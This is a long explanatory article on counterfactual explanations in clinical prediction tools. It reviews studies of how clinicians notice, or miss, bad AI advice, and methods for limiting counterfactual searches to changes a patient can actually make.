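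The researchers first checked the composite scans with a program that outlines the parts of the heart, and the program recognised them well. They then showed the tool to a paediatric cardiologist and a data scientist, who both found it easier to interpret than many existing methods. But the cardiologist saw that some of the scans were anatomically impossible. The muscle of the left ventricle surrounds the chamber that holds the blood, so one can't change shape without the other.

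His objection affects how to read the main test, in which Guo and colleagues made 23,226 composites from 100 scans. Replacing only the muscle of the left ventricle never changed a prediction, although a thickened muscle is one of the first things clinicians look for in severe hypertension. Guo and colleagues think it more likely that the swap produced misleading scans than that the model ignores the muscle. The cardiologist, too, was worried about how the tool swapped the parts, not about the idea behind it. Two experts can't show how cardiologists in general would react, but he judged the explanation separately from the model, as a careful reader should.

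The separation is hard to make because an implausible counterfactual can have several causes. Earlier examples show how different the right response can be:

| What looks wrong | Likely cause | What it means for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "Be 55 instead of 60" | Age really does affect risk, and nobody told the search that it is fixed | Nothing |
| A maximum heart rate of 39 | The search reached values unlike any patient's | Little, for ordinary patients |
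| Less oxygen for a patient who needs it | The model uses staff decisions as a sign of illness | It may be sound here but fail where staff give oxygen differently |
| Lower risk with asthma | The model learned the effect of intensive care | Staff should not use it to decide who can go home |

A clinician who dismisses the alert in the first case rejects a sound prediction because the search behind the explanation was badly configured. In the last case, the clinician is right to lose trust. All four cases look like software mistakes on the screen, and a clinician at the bedside seldom has the information to tell them apart. The developer is better placed to do so, by checking whether the altered values resemble any real patient's and how well the model predicts for patients like this one.

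Clinicians may also look at explanations mostly when they already doubt the prediction. One HIV clinician quoted in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* would open the explanation only if the predicted risk did not match their own impression of the patient. A medically impossible suggestion would then confirm the doubt, and the clinician would probably overrule the model, even when the prediction reflected something the clinician had missed.

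The experiments with counterfactuals don't measure the size of this effect, because none of them showed clinicians the same prediction with a possible suggestion and with an impossible one. The closest evidence is the ten additional correct outputs that Lee and Chew's participants rejected, but they did so after seeing feasible counterfactuals.

Impossible suggestions probably damage trust most when a tool is new. Rahman and colleagues concluded that explanations matter most while clinicians are forming their first impression, and less once they have seen how often the predictions come true. A doctor can more easily dismiss a suggestion that the patient become younger after seeing the tool give a hundred good warnings than on the first day, when there is little else to judge the tool by.

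## Whether clinicians notice and reject bad suggestions

Developers often answer worries about bad suggestions by pointing out that a clinician makes the final decision, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Human review protects against an impossible or inadvisable suggestion only if the clinician looks at the suggestion, recognises what is wrong with it, has time to check it against the patient, and then discounts the rest of the output by the right amount.

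The safeguard works fully only if all four premises hold in the same case, so their probabilities multiply. A clinician who managed each step nine times in ten would get through all four in $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of cases. The failures differ in their consequences, though, because a clinician who misses the fault in an explanation can harm a patient by following its advice, which can't happen if the clinician never looks at it.

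### Looking at the explanation

Clinicians often skip explanations. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), 29 participants could switch the software on and off and choose whether to open its explanations. Nearly half opened none, and only four opened more than half. Those who opened an explanation looked at it for about four seconds. The researchers attributed this to time pressure.

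Intensive care doctors in a more realistic experiment looked closely at an AI's advice, but not much more closely at the reasons for it. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated ward in London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor, for the next hour, then saw the AI's recommended doses on a screen and chose again.

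The AI was fictitious, and the researchers wrote its recommendations. Each doctor saw six, two of which were unsafe because the doses were far too high or far too low. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase vasopressors for a patient with already high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. The doctors believed that the tool had performed well on past data but had not yet been tested prospectively.

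The screen offered four explanations with each recommendation: how much better the AI estimated the recommended dose to be than the alternatives, the five most important features, the three most influential training cases, and the predicted change in short-term mortality after a change in dose. The last is close to a counterfactual explanation because it links a change in one input to a change in predicted risk.

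In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed usable eye-tracking recordings from 19 doctors, half of those in the study. They counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. That difference could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out that doctors looked at the explanations somewhat more when something seemed wrong.

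The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but doctors who rated an explanation more useful did not look at it more. A hospital that surveys its staff about explanations will therefore learn little about whether anyone reads them.

Clinicians who skip explanations protect patients from the bad suggestions in them, but also miss any warning that the model is flawed. If a deterioration model treats asthma as a sign of low risk, as the pneumonia model did, an explanation is one of the few places where a doctor on the ward could discover this.

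### Spotting an extreme dose

After seeing the AI's advice, each doctor in the simulation said whether they would stop the doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers asked separately whether the doctor agreed with the advice, because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, about 63 of 76. The figure is 92% if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion, which assumes that the senior doctor would be available and would reject the advice.

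They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44 of 152. The abstract compares this with the 92%, but the fair comparison is with the 83%, which also counts only outright stops. About four in ten outright stops were of safe recommendations.

The 83% figure is probably too high for most bad advice. Festor and colleagues deliberately chose extreme doses and acknowledge that this may have inflated the share stopped. In the eye-tracking analysis, a typical doctor's noradrenaline dose before seeing any advice differed from the group's average by 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute. After seeing unsafe advice, the doctors settled on doses that differed from that advice by an average of 0.30. The unsafe recommendations were therefore far outside the range in which these doctors disagreed with one another.

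The doctors had also chosen a dose before the AI gave one, so they could compare the two numbers. They seem to have relied on this comparison, because they looked back at the chart or the monitor no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Many hospital tools show their output before the clinician has decided. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), a trade news article on what seems to be the skin disease study that Columbia described, reports that people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming their own view. Clinicians performed best when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

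In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse in the simulation also tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, had meant to stop the unsafe doses but then agreed to let them run.

### Missing an error that no single patient reveals

Doctors do much worse when the advice looks reasonable each time. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) analysed the decisions of 223 people from the paid survey site Prolific who said they worked as doctors. The participants treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. For each one, they saw an AI label of "highly sensitive" or "lowly sensitive" to a new drug, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

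Both groups responded to the drug in the same way, so the labels were irrelevant. In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was the difference between the two recovery rates, in percentage points.

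| | Drug that works (105 doctors) | Useless drug (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the experiment with the working drug, the average doctor treated about ten fewer of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients than of the 30 "highly sensitive" ones. The drug raised a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the wrong label led to about five fewer recoveries per doctor.

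Following the labels also made it harder to discover that they were wrong. In the same experiment, the average doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. But a lack of evidence can't be the whole explanation. With the useless drug, the average doctor treated about 11 "lowly sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. Roughly 8 of the 11 and 13 of the 19 would have recovered, almost the same rate, yet the doctors still rated the drug at 47.

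In the experiment with the working drug, doctors' stated views of the AI's reliability again did not predict how often they gave the treatment.

Vinas and colleagues read their results more charitably, noting that doctors are trained to follow protocols and classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and that a participant who knows nothing about a disease may sensibly defer to a system that appears to have relevant information. A real doctor would also know the patient's history and other illnesses, and could find out whether anyone had validated the software, so the experiment probably overstates how long a hospital doctor would follow a wrong label. But few hospital doctors get feedback as clear as 60 immediate outcomes in a row, and even that did not stop participants from following the wrong label.

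Smaller studies with more familiar tasks found similar results. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights and Factors to Prevent the Passive Adherence of GPs*, a 2021 pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. In everyday cases with correct advice, correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, the doctors missed the fault. Their correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, while their confidence rose by 5.7 points.

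Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had all had such training. Those who received advice with errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice.

### Why less oxygen is harder to catch than a lower age

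Neither Festor and colleagues nor Vinas and colleagues showed doctors an impossible counterfactual, so their results are indirect evidence of how doctors would respond to one. The extreme doses are the closer match for a suggestion such as "be 55 instead of 60", because both are obviously wrong. Recognising that a patient can't become younger takes no medical knowledge, so a clinician who reads the suggestion will almost always catch the error.

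Clinicians can reject an impossible suggestion only if they read it. The counterfactuals that DiCE produced for patients at risk of respiratory failure changed an average of 30 features each. A suggestion to lower the patient's age is easy to miss in four seconds when it is one of 30 rows, especially if the other rows look sensible.

A bad suggestion to lower a patient's oxygen isn't obviously wrong, because lowering it is good advice for some patients every day. An explanation might suggest moving a ward patient from 28% oxygen to room air (21%). To tell whether the patient has recovered or still needs the extra oxygen, the nurse needs recent readings, the patient's target and perhaps information from the previous shift. Some people with severe chronic lung disease have a lower target than other patients, so a reading that is too low for one patient may be acceptable for another.

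The suggested seven-point drop in delivered oxygen is also small, the kind of adjustment nurses often make, whereas the noradrenaline doses that the intensive care doctors rejected were far from anything they would have prescribed. If clinicians spot bad advice mainly by noticing that it is far from what they would do, they will miss bad advice that is close to it.

Bad suggestions about laboratory values are harder still to notice, because the target is usually a good result. If an explanation gives a creatinine of 72 μmol/L instead of 180, any doctor would want that value, since it indicates healthier kidneys. A doctor who treats it as a goal might give fluids, which can lower creatinine in a dehydrated patient but can make a patient with heart failure much worse. The mistake happens when the doctor chooses a treatment to reach the value, and the screen gives no help with that choice.

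These suggestions resemble the wrong labels in Vinas and colleagues' experiments more than they resemble the extreme doses. A label such as "lowly sensitive" looked reasonable for each patient, and a doctor could discover that it was wrong only by comparing many patients. Similarly, a nurse who sees one patient at a time could not tell that a model has learned to associate oxygen with deterioration, but the developer has the records that would show the pattern.

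A clinician who sees a tool suggest a lower age may reasonably conclude that its other suggested values are not advice either. If the developer blocks only changes to age and sex, the remaining suggestions come from the same search and are no safer, but they look more credible, so clinicians might catch fewer of the dangerous ones. This is a guess about behaviour that the experiments above don't test, but it follows from how people seem to spot bad advice.

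### Having time to check

The doctors in the simulation had no time pressure. They took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient, including the examination, and had nobody else to look after. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation could not reproduce the competing demands of a real intensive care unit. Doctors on a busy night would probably stop a smaller share of unsafe doses than those in the simulation did, but the actual share is unknown.

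Even a few minutes per alert adds up. Suppose a hospital has 200 ward patients and the software flags the highest-scoring 5%. Ten patients would be flagged at any time, and a nurse or doctor who spent five minutes checking each would need 50 minutes for one round, during which some of the scores would change.

A clinician can see in four seconds that a patient can't return to age 55, but checking an oxygen suggestion properly means going to the bedside or opening the record. Rushed clinicians will therefore still catch the harmless faults but miss the dangerous ones more often.

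Some of the safety in the simulation depended on doctors asking a senior colleague for a second opinion, which also takes time. Junior doctors asked far more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%). Requests rose from 40% before the doctors saw any advice to 57% after unsafe advice, so the AI's extreme doses prompted some of them. Doctors in the simulation didn't have to wait or disturb anyone to ask, but at night a junior doctor may have to wake someone or wait for a colleague who is busy with another patient.

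More time doesn't guarantee that doctors will check a suggestion, either. The doctors could have gone back to the chart after seeing the unsafe doses, and they generally didn't. This did little harm when the doses were extreme, but they would have needed the chart to catch a subtler error.

### Discounting the rest of the output

A clinician who notices a bad suggestion still has to decide how much to trust the prediction that came with it, and trusting it too much or too little can harm the patient.

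Doctors can reject advice and still drift towards it. Festor and colleagues measured the influence of the advice with a standard formula:

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

An influence score of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means that the doctor adopted it. For example, if a doctor would have given 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline but settles on 0.18 after seeing advice to give 0.50, the influence is 0.08/0.40, or 0.2. This doctor might well still say that they would stop the AI's dose. Across the experiment, the influence of unsafe advice did not differ significantly from that of safe advice. Noradrenaline doses moved by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The 0.08 shift is about twice the usual distance between one doctor's own dose and the group's average.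 The doctors who moved furthest also tended to ask for senior help, which would limit the harm where that help is available.

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction alone, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Dismissing correct advice harmed participants' overall performance more than following wrong advice did, and they mostly dismissed correct advice when they were unsure.

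*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version of this trial since published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The AI was right on 80% of the scans. When its annotated advice was correct, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A doctor who would be right 80% of the time alone would then be right about 88% of the time. Reading time fell by less than two seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

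The result depends partly on how often the AI was right. It was right on 40 of the 50 scans, so doctors had 40 chances to reject correct advice and only 10 to accept wrong advice. A doctor who rejected a fifth of the correct outputs and accepted half of the wrong ones would wrongly reject eight and wrongly accept five, despite being much more likely to make a mistake when the AI was wrong. A hospital can't conclude from this trial that its doctors are good at catching errors. The trial does show that doubting the AI leads doctors to reject some correct advice, and that they make more of these mistakes when the software is more accurate.

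The brain scan annotations also marked a place on the scan where a doctor could check for blood. A counterfactual explanation that gives lower oxygen as the way to a lower score describes a patient who does not exist, so the nurse has nothing to look at. The benefit of explanations in this trial may therefore not carry over to counterfactuals. It may not carry over to all images either, since Festor and colleagues cite imaging experiments in which explanations failed to help physicians identify biased models.

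Other studies also find that doctors give too little weight to advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, heart recordings and endoscopy. The participants gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Advice improved their accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average, and ignoring good advice was a more common and more serious problem than following bad advice. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners assessed the risk of urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis convinced them less than an equally informative rapid test, so they were judging the source as well as the information.

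Committing to an opinion first may help doctors resist bad advice but also make them slower to accept good advice. If 1 in 100 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in Festor and colleagues' simulation, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones, or roughly 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Doctors who saw so little unsafe advice might behave differently, and stopping a safe dose does little harm if the doctor's own dose is just as good. That is often likely in sepsis, because nobody knows the best dose of fluid or vasopressor for a particular patient.

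Wrongly rejecting a deterioration alert is riskier, because the clinician may then do nothing. When a correct alert comes with a suggestion to reduce oxygen, the clinician has to reject the suggestion and still act on the alert. The doctors in the simulation never had to do this, because each recommendation was a pair of doses that they could stop or let run. If ward staff dismissed correct alerts as often as those doctors stopped safe doses, they would overlook about 9 of every 30 patients the software had correctly flagged.

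## Limiting suggestions to changes that can be made

Hurried clinicians will miss some bad suggestions, so a safer design keeps those suggestions off the screen. Developers can do this by telling the search for a counterfactual which changes it may make. The original search looks for the smallest change to a patient's record that gives the wanted prediction. The limited search looks for the smallest allowed change:

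$$\min_{a}\; d(x,\,x+a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)<t\;\text{ and }\;a\in A(x)$$

Here $x$ is the patient's record, $a$ is the change to each feature, $f$ is the model and $t$ is the score at which the flag appears. $A(x)$ is the set of changes allowed for a patient with that record. The set varies between patients because, for example, only a smoker can quit smoking.

### Four kinds of limit

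Kothari and colleagues list the common limits and write each as an equation or inequality that ordinary optimisation software can enforce. A feature fixed by a constraint such as $a_{\text{age}}=0$ still counts towards the score, but the search can't change it.

A one-way limit such as $a_{\text{heart attacks}}\ge 0$ lets a count of past heart attacks rise but not fall. This matches how a medical history can change, but the change it allows is usually harmful. With the pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death, a search with a one-way limit on asthma could still lower a patient's predicted risk by adding asthma to their history. If the output might serve as advice, it is safer to hold such features constant.

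A range can limit either the final value or the size of the change. For a patient with a BMI of 19, the final value should be limited to at least 18.5, the usual cut-off for being underweight. For a patient with a BMI of 40 who is about to have surgery, the change should be limited to what is achievable in the time available, such as a drop of at most 2 points.

Linked features have to change together. Laboratories calculate eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, from creatinine, age and sex, so a search that lowers creatinine must also raise eGFR by the matching amount. Other links involve time. For example, if a model uses both age and years since a diabetes diagnosis, the search must follow the rule $a_{\text{years}}\le a_{\text{age}}$.

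Categories need links too, because models often store a category as several yes-or-no features, and exactly one of them has to be "yes". For some categories the developer also has to say which moves are possible. Kothari and colleagues use a grid for this. A grid for smoking might look like this:

| From | To never smoked | To smokes | To has quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
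| Smokes | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has quit | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

Without the grid, a search could turn a smoker into someone who has never smoked, which usually lowers the predicted risk more than quitting does.

Many tools can enforce limits on single features but not on the links between them. Kothari and colleagues tested DiCE, which produced many of the medical counterfactuals described earlier, on three lending datasets. Depending on the dataset and the model, 16.6% to 57.7% of the people refused credit got a suggestion that broke a limit involving several features at once. A reader would have trouble spotting some of these violations, because on one dataset about 27% of people got a suggestion that changed five or more features.

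Leaving out the links also makes success look easier than it is. On the same dataset, a tool that enforced only one-way and whole-number limits seemed to find a way for about 99% of the refused applicants to get a loan. When Kothari and colleagues enforced every limit, 22% of the refused applicants had no way to get one.

### The age and BMI example with limits

The patient in the earlier worked example is 60 and has a BMI of 30. The unlimited search suggested an age of 55. With age fixed, it suggests lowering BMI to just under 26.7, a larger change by the search's measure but one the patient can make.

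Fixing age doesn't remove its influence on the explanation. Each extra year adds 0.08 to the score, and the patient has to offset it with another two-thirds of a BMI point:

| Age | BMI needed to clear the flag |
|---|---|
| 50 | Just under 33.3 |
| 60 | Just under 26.7 |
| 70 | Just under 20 |
| 75 | Just under 16.7 |

Fixing age stops the search from suggesting that a patient become younger, but without a minimum BMI, it would suggest that a 75-year-old become underweight, which is dangerous. With a minimum of 18.5, no patient aged 73 or over can clear the flag by losing weight, and the program should report that.

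Suppose the 60-year-old is 1.70 metres tall and has surgery in twelve weeks. At half a kilogram a week, they could lose about 6 kilograms, or 2 BMI points. At a BMI of 28 the score is 0.16 and the risk is 54%, so the flag stays on and the output should be "no allowed change clears this flag".

### Hard constraints and penalties

A search that only penalises changes to age can't show the clinician that the patient has no option. It would suggest a BMI of 28 and an age just under 58, because changing the age is the only way left to clear the flag. If the developer raises the penalty far enough, the search returns a record that the model still rates as high risk. The penalty in Xiang and Lenskiy's search had the same weakness, and it failed to stop the search from lowering women's ages.

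Some researchers state a limit as a hard constraint and then solve it as a penalty. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, require an altered record to be realistic, which they measure by how common such records are among people with the wanted outcome. In symbols, the requirement is $p(x'\mid y')\ge\delta$, where $y'$ is the wanted outcome. Their program replaces this with the penalty

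$$\max\big(\delta-p(x'\mid y'),\,0\big),$$

which costs nothing when the record is common enough and more as it gets rarer. They give this penalty a weight of 10,000 and the term for changing the prediction a weight of 100,000. The program can therefore accept an unrealistic record if it needs one to change the prediction.

A penalty is a good way to keep suggestions realistic, because the boundary between realistic and unrealistic patients is not exact. Furman and colleagues set $\delta$ so that about a quarter of the real training records fall below it, and a hard rule at that level would treat many real people as impossible. But the limits on changing age are clear, so age needs a hard constraint. Penalties are more useful for preferences, such as favouring a change of diet over a new drug when both would work.

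### Enforcing limits during the search

A mask is one way to build a hard constraint into the search. Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *RealAC*, give each feature a mask value $m$, which is 1 if the feature is frozen and 0 if it may change. A neural network proposes an altered record $\hat x$, and the program combines it with the original, feature by feature:

$$x'=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot\hat x$$

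Suppose the network proposes an age of 57 and a BMI of 28 for the 60-year-old, which would clear the flag. With age frozen, the program keeps the BMI of 28 but copies the age of 60 back from the original record, and the flag returns. RealAC therefore also penalises changes to frozen features during training, so that the network learns to propose records that clear the flag without such changes. The penalty doesn't need to prevent every change to a frozen feature, because the mask restores the original values.

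On a diabetes dataset, 98.7% of RealAC's counterfactuals changed the prediction, versus 95% for DiCE. They were also further from the patients' records than those of any of the eight methods it was compared with. But Arefeen and colleagues chose the frozen features at random, so some runs may have frozen glucose and let the number of pregnancies change. The results don't show how well the method works with the limits a doctor would set. On an artificial dataset with 13 features, the method worked well with up to about six frozen, but found fewer counterfactuals that changed the prediction when more were frozen.

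A mask can freeze a feature, but it can't set a range or a one-way limit. *ElliCE* handles all three constraints. It searches in small steps, each in a direction that brings the prediction closer to the wanted one. For a fixed feature, it sets that part of the step to zero. For a range, it takes the step and then moves any value outside the range back to the nearest allowed one. In the surgery example, BMI would fall from 30 to 28 and stay there. A one-way limit is a range that starts or ends at the patient's current value.

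In the published example, which comes from lending, one of the program's suggestions was to change an applicant's age. After the researchers limited its suggestions to changes that can be made, the program suggested a smaller loan over a shorter period.

ElliCE mainly looks for counterfactuals that still work if someone replaces the model with another that fits the data almost as well. On a diabetes dataset, 98% of its counterfactuals worked for every model in a set of retrained neural networks, compared with 86% for an older method, ROAR. They also required larger changes, with an average distance of 2.15 instead of 1.86. Larger changes are harder to keep within the limits. If this added safety margin lowered the BMI target from 26.7 to 26, a patient who could only reach 26.5 would have no reliable option.

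### Filtering suggestions afterwards

A developer can also generate counterfactuals with any program and then discard those that break a limit. This suits a hospital that has bought a tool and can't change how its search works. Kothari and colleagues describe a test that checks whether any allowed change leads from the original record to the altered one. It can handle linked features as well as single ones.

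But filtering can only choose among the suggestions it receives. If a tool produces ten counterfactuals for the 60-year-old and all ten lower the patient's age, the filter discards them all, although a BMI of 26.6 would have worked. The clinician sees an empty list and can't tell whether the patient has no options or the tool missed them.

Searches limited to allowed changes can miss options too. On home equity loan data, the search tool DiCE found no such change that would reverse the decision for 42.7% of the applicants one model had refused. Kothari and colleagues checked every allowed change for these applicants and found that about half of them had one that would have reversed the decision. DiCE gave the same message, which suggested trying different settings, whether or not such a change existed.

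### Proving that no allowed change exists

To prove that nothing works, a program has to check every allowed change. Kothari and colleagues call the records a person could arrive at through allowed changes the reachable set, and build it as follows:

1. Find the smallest allowed change that is not yet on the list.
2. Add the resulting record to the list.
3. Block that change and repeat until no allowed changes remain.

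The program then runs the model on every record in the set. For the patient awaiting surgery, with BMI in whole points, the set has three records:

| Age | BMI | Score | Risk | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 0.40 | 60% | On |
| 60 | 29 | 0.28 | 57% | On |
| 60 | 28 | 0.16 | 54% | On |

The flag stays on in all three records, so the program can certify that no allowed change clears it. A single record without the flag would have proved that some allowed change does. If the program runs out of time before listing every record, and the flag has stayed on in all of them so far, it should report that the answer is unknown.

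The sets can be impractically large. Five features with ten possible values each give 100,000 records, and ten such features give 10 billion. Kothari and colleagues reduce the work by splitting the features into groups that have no links between them and listing the changes for each group separately. The set depends on the patient and the limits but not on the model, so a hospital can reuse it after retraining.

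A developer can sometimes prove that an allowed change would remove a patient's flag, without running the model on the records that patient could reach. Suppose the data include 1,000 patients who stayed well, and 30 of them have records that the current patient could reach. A model that wrongly flags fewer than 30 of the 1,000 can't have flagged all 30, so at least one reachable record has no flag. This works only when the data contain enough patients with reachable records.

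Listing every record is possible only if each feature has a limited number of values, and BMI can take fractional values such as 28.4. This doesn't matter in the worked example, because the score falls steadily as BMI falls and 28 is the lowest BMI the patient can reach. But a model built from decision trees might clear the flag at 28.4 and not at 28 or 29, and a list of whole-number BMIs would miss that option.

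Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, deal with this by drawing allowed changes at random. If none of $n$ draws gives the wanted prediction, they can say with confidence $1-\alpha$ that less than a share $\tau$ of all allowed changes would do so, provided that

$$n>\frac{\log\alpha}{\log(1-\tau)} .$$

The program needs 299 random draws, none of which clears the flag, for 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 allowed changes work, and 2,995 for fewer than 1 in 1,000. This is weaker than a proof, because a narrow band of values that clears the flag could fall between the draws. Missing such a band matters little for advice, since a patient could hardly aim for a BMI between 28.39 and 28.41.

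A clinician could misread "no allowed change clears this flag" as "nothing can be done", but the message applies only to the model's own features and the listed limits. The surgical team could still treat the patient's anaemia, which the model doesn't include, or postpone the operation by eight weeks to give the patient time to lose 10 kilograms, slightly more than they need to.

### Limits in two medical studies

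*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* shows that simple limits can achieve little. The study used 615 patient records, only 30 of them from people with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver). Its author set DiCE to keep age and sex fixed and each of ten blood markers within 3.5 standard deviations of the average. No counterfactual changed a patient's age or sex.

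However, the range covers nearly every value a patient could have, and it limits the final value, not the size of the change, so a marker could move by as much as seven standard deviations. DiCE's random search doesn't always stay within even this range, although it did in the reported run.

Some of the results were changes that no doctor would want. For one patient with cirrhosis, the counterfactual that changed the prediction to "healthy donor" raised albumin, a protein that a recovering liver makes more of, by 2.5 standard deviations. It also raised bilirubin by 2.2 standard deviations, although high bilirubin is a sign of a failing liver. A second counterfactual, which changed the prediction from cirrhosis to hepatitis, raised two liver enzymes that normally fall as the liver recovers. The author interprets these increases as movement towards the model's boundary for hepatitis, and calls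 the counterfactuals exploratory.

The search also gave different results on different runs. For what appears to be the same patient and the same target, another run produced two counterfactuals that changed only cholesterol, creatinine, total protein and one liver enzyme, leaving albumin, bilirubin and four other markers as they were. A doctor who took any of these counterfactuals as a goal would be aiming for values that the random search happened to produce.

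*A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations* (Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues, 2022) presents counterfactuals designed as advice for preventing type 2 diabetes. The study used Canadian primary care records of 2,791 people who later developed the disease and 2,791 who did not. Its model draws a boundary around the records typical of each group, and the counterfactual is the point nearest to a person's record that lies inside the low-risk boundary and outside the high-risk one.

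In one study, the researchers fixed age and sex and kept the search for suggested changes from removing hypertension, because it is a chronic condition and the database doesn't record when it ends. They acknowledge that the search could in principle still add hypertension to a patient who doesn't have it.

The nearest low-risk point lies just inside the boundary, where a small rise in blood sugar would put the patient back at high risk. Lenatti and colleagues therefore shrank the low-risk region to include fewer people who later developed diabetes. For a 63-year-old woman with a fasting blood sugar of 6.2 mmol/L and a systolic blood pressure of 133, this lowered the targets from 5.3 and 124 to 4.5 and 114. The stricter version found a counterfactual for 65% of the patients it was tried on, compared with 99.6% for the original, although the two groups of patients were not the same.

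Seven clinicians then judged some of the stricter targets. All agreed with those for the 63-year-old woman, but they split four to three in favour of the target for a 55-year-old man, whose BMI would go from 44.1 to 40. The critics thought the weight loss too small to reduce his risk. Lenatti and colleagues reply that it is a 9% reduction and that they were looking for the smallest useful change in a fairly short time, but the clinicians had not been told in the survey how long the patient had to lose the weight.

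The printed targets also have faults that the paper doesn't discuss. The woman's HDL, the "good" cholesterol, would fall from 1.1 to 0.8 mmol/L, although the paper lists the optimal level for women as above 1.3. Every clinician accepted her targets. The man's total cholesterol would rise from 5.9 to 6.2 while his LDL and HDL stayed the same and his triglycerides fell. Total cholesterol is mostly the sum of LDL, HDL and a remainder that tends to follow triglycerides, so it should have fallen slightly. Allowing HDL only to rise would have prevented the first error, and linking the cholesterol features would have prevented the second.

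### Incomplete lists of limits

Nobody can list every limit in advance, and some apply only to one patient. The clinicians in Lenatti and colleagues' survey pointed out that people with restricted mobility may not be able to exercise enough to reach the targets. Metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar, is unsuitable for many people with kidney or liver disease.

If the list is missing a limit, a suggested change may be impossible, but a finding that no change would work would still hold, because adding the limit could only remove options. For the same reason, Cheon and colleagues describe the responsiveness score as an upper bound when the list contains only basic limits. Kothari and colleagues advise developers to use such lists to find models that leave people without options, not to certify that a model is safe.

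Software could prompt for personal limits, and RealAC lets the user freeze features for each patient. Entering these limits takes time that ward staff may not have, but it might be worthwhile at a diabetes prevention visit, where the doctor would discuss diet and exercise anyway. A language model could search the patient's notes for limits missing from the structured record, but any mistakes it made would end up in the list.

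Clinicians will also disagree about limits. Cheon and colleagues suggest running the check with each proposed list of limits to see whether the result changes. Suppose a surgeon thinks the 60-year-old can lose 2 BMI points before the operation and a dietitian thinks 3. The patient needs to lose 3.33 points, so the result is the same under both limits and the team doesn't have to settle the disagreement. If a second dietitian says 4, the result depends on who is right, and the team should find out before relying on it.

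### Learning limits from data or from clinicians

Developers would rather have a program learn the limits than write them by hand. RealAC tries to learn which features move together by measuring their mutual information, which is how much knowing one feature helps to predict another. It favours counterfactuals that roughly preserve the mutual information of each pair.

Arefeen and colleagues report that matching the statistics of a dataset can miss exact rules, such as the rule in one of their artificial datasets that two features always add up to 100. Part of the reason is that mutual information doesn't record direction, so two features that rise together can have the same mutual information as two that move in opposite directions. Rules such as the formula for BMI therefore still need to be written down.

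Xiang and Lenskiy's search showed that learned patterns can't replace a rule on age either, because data from many patients show which records exist but not which of them a particular patient can reach.

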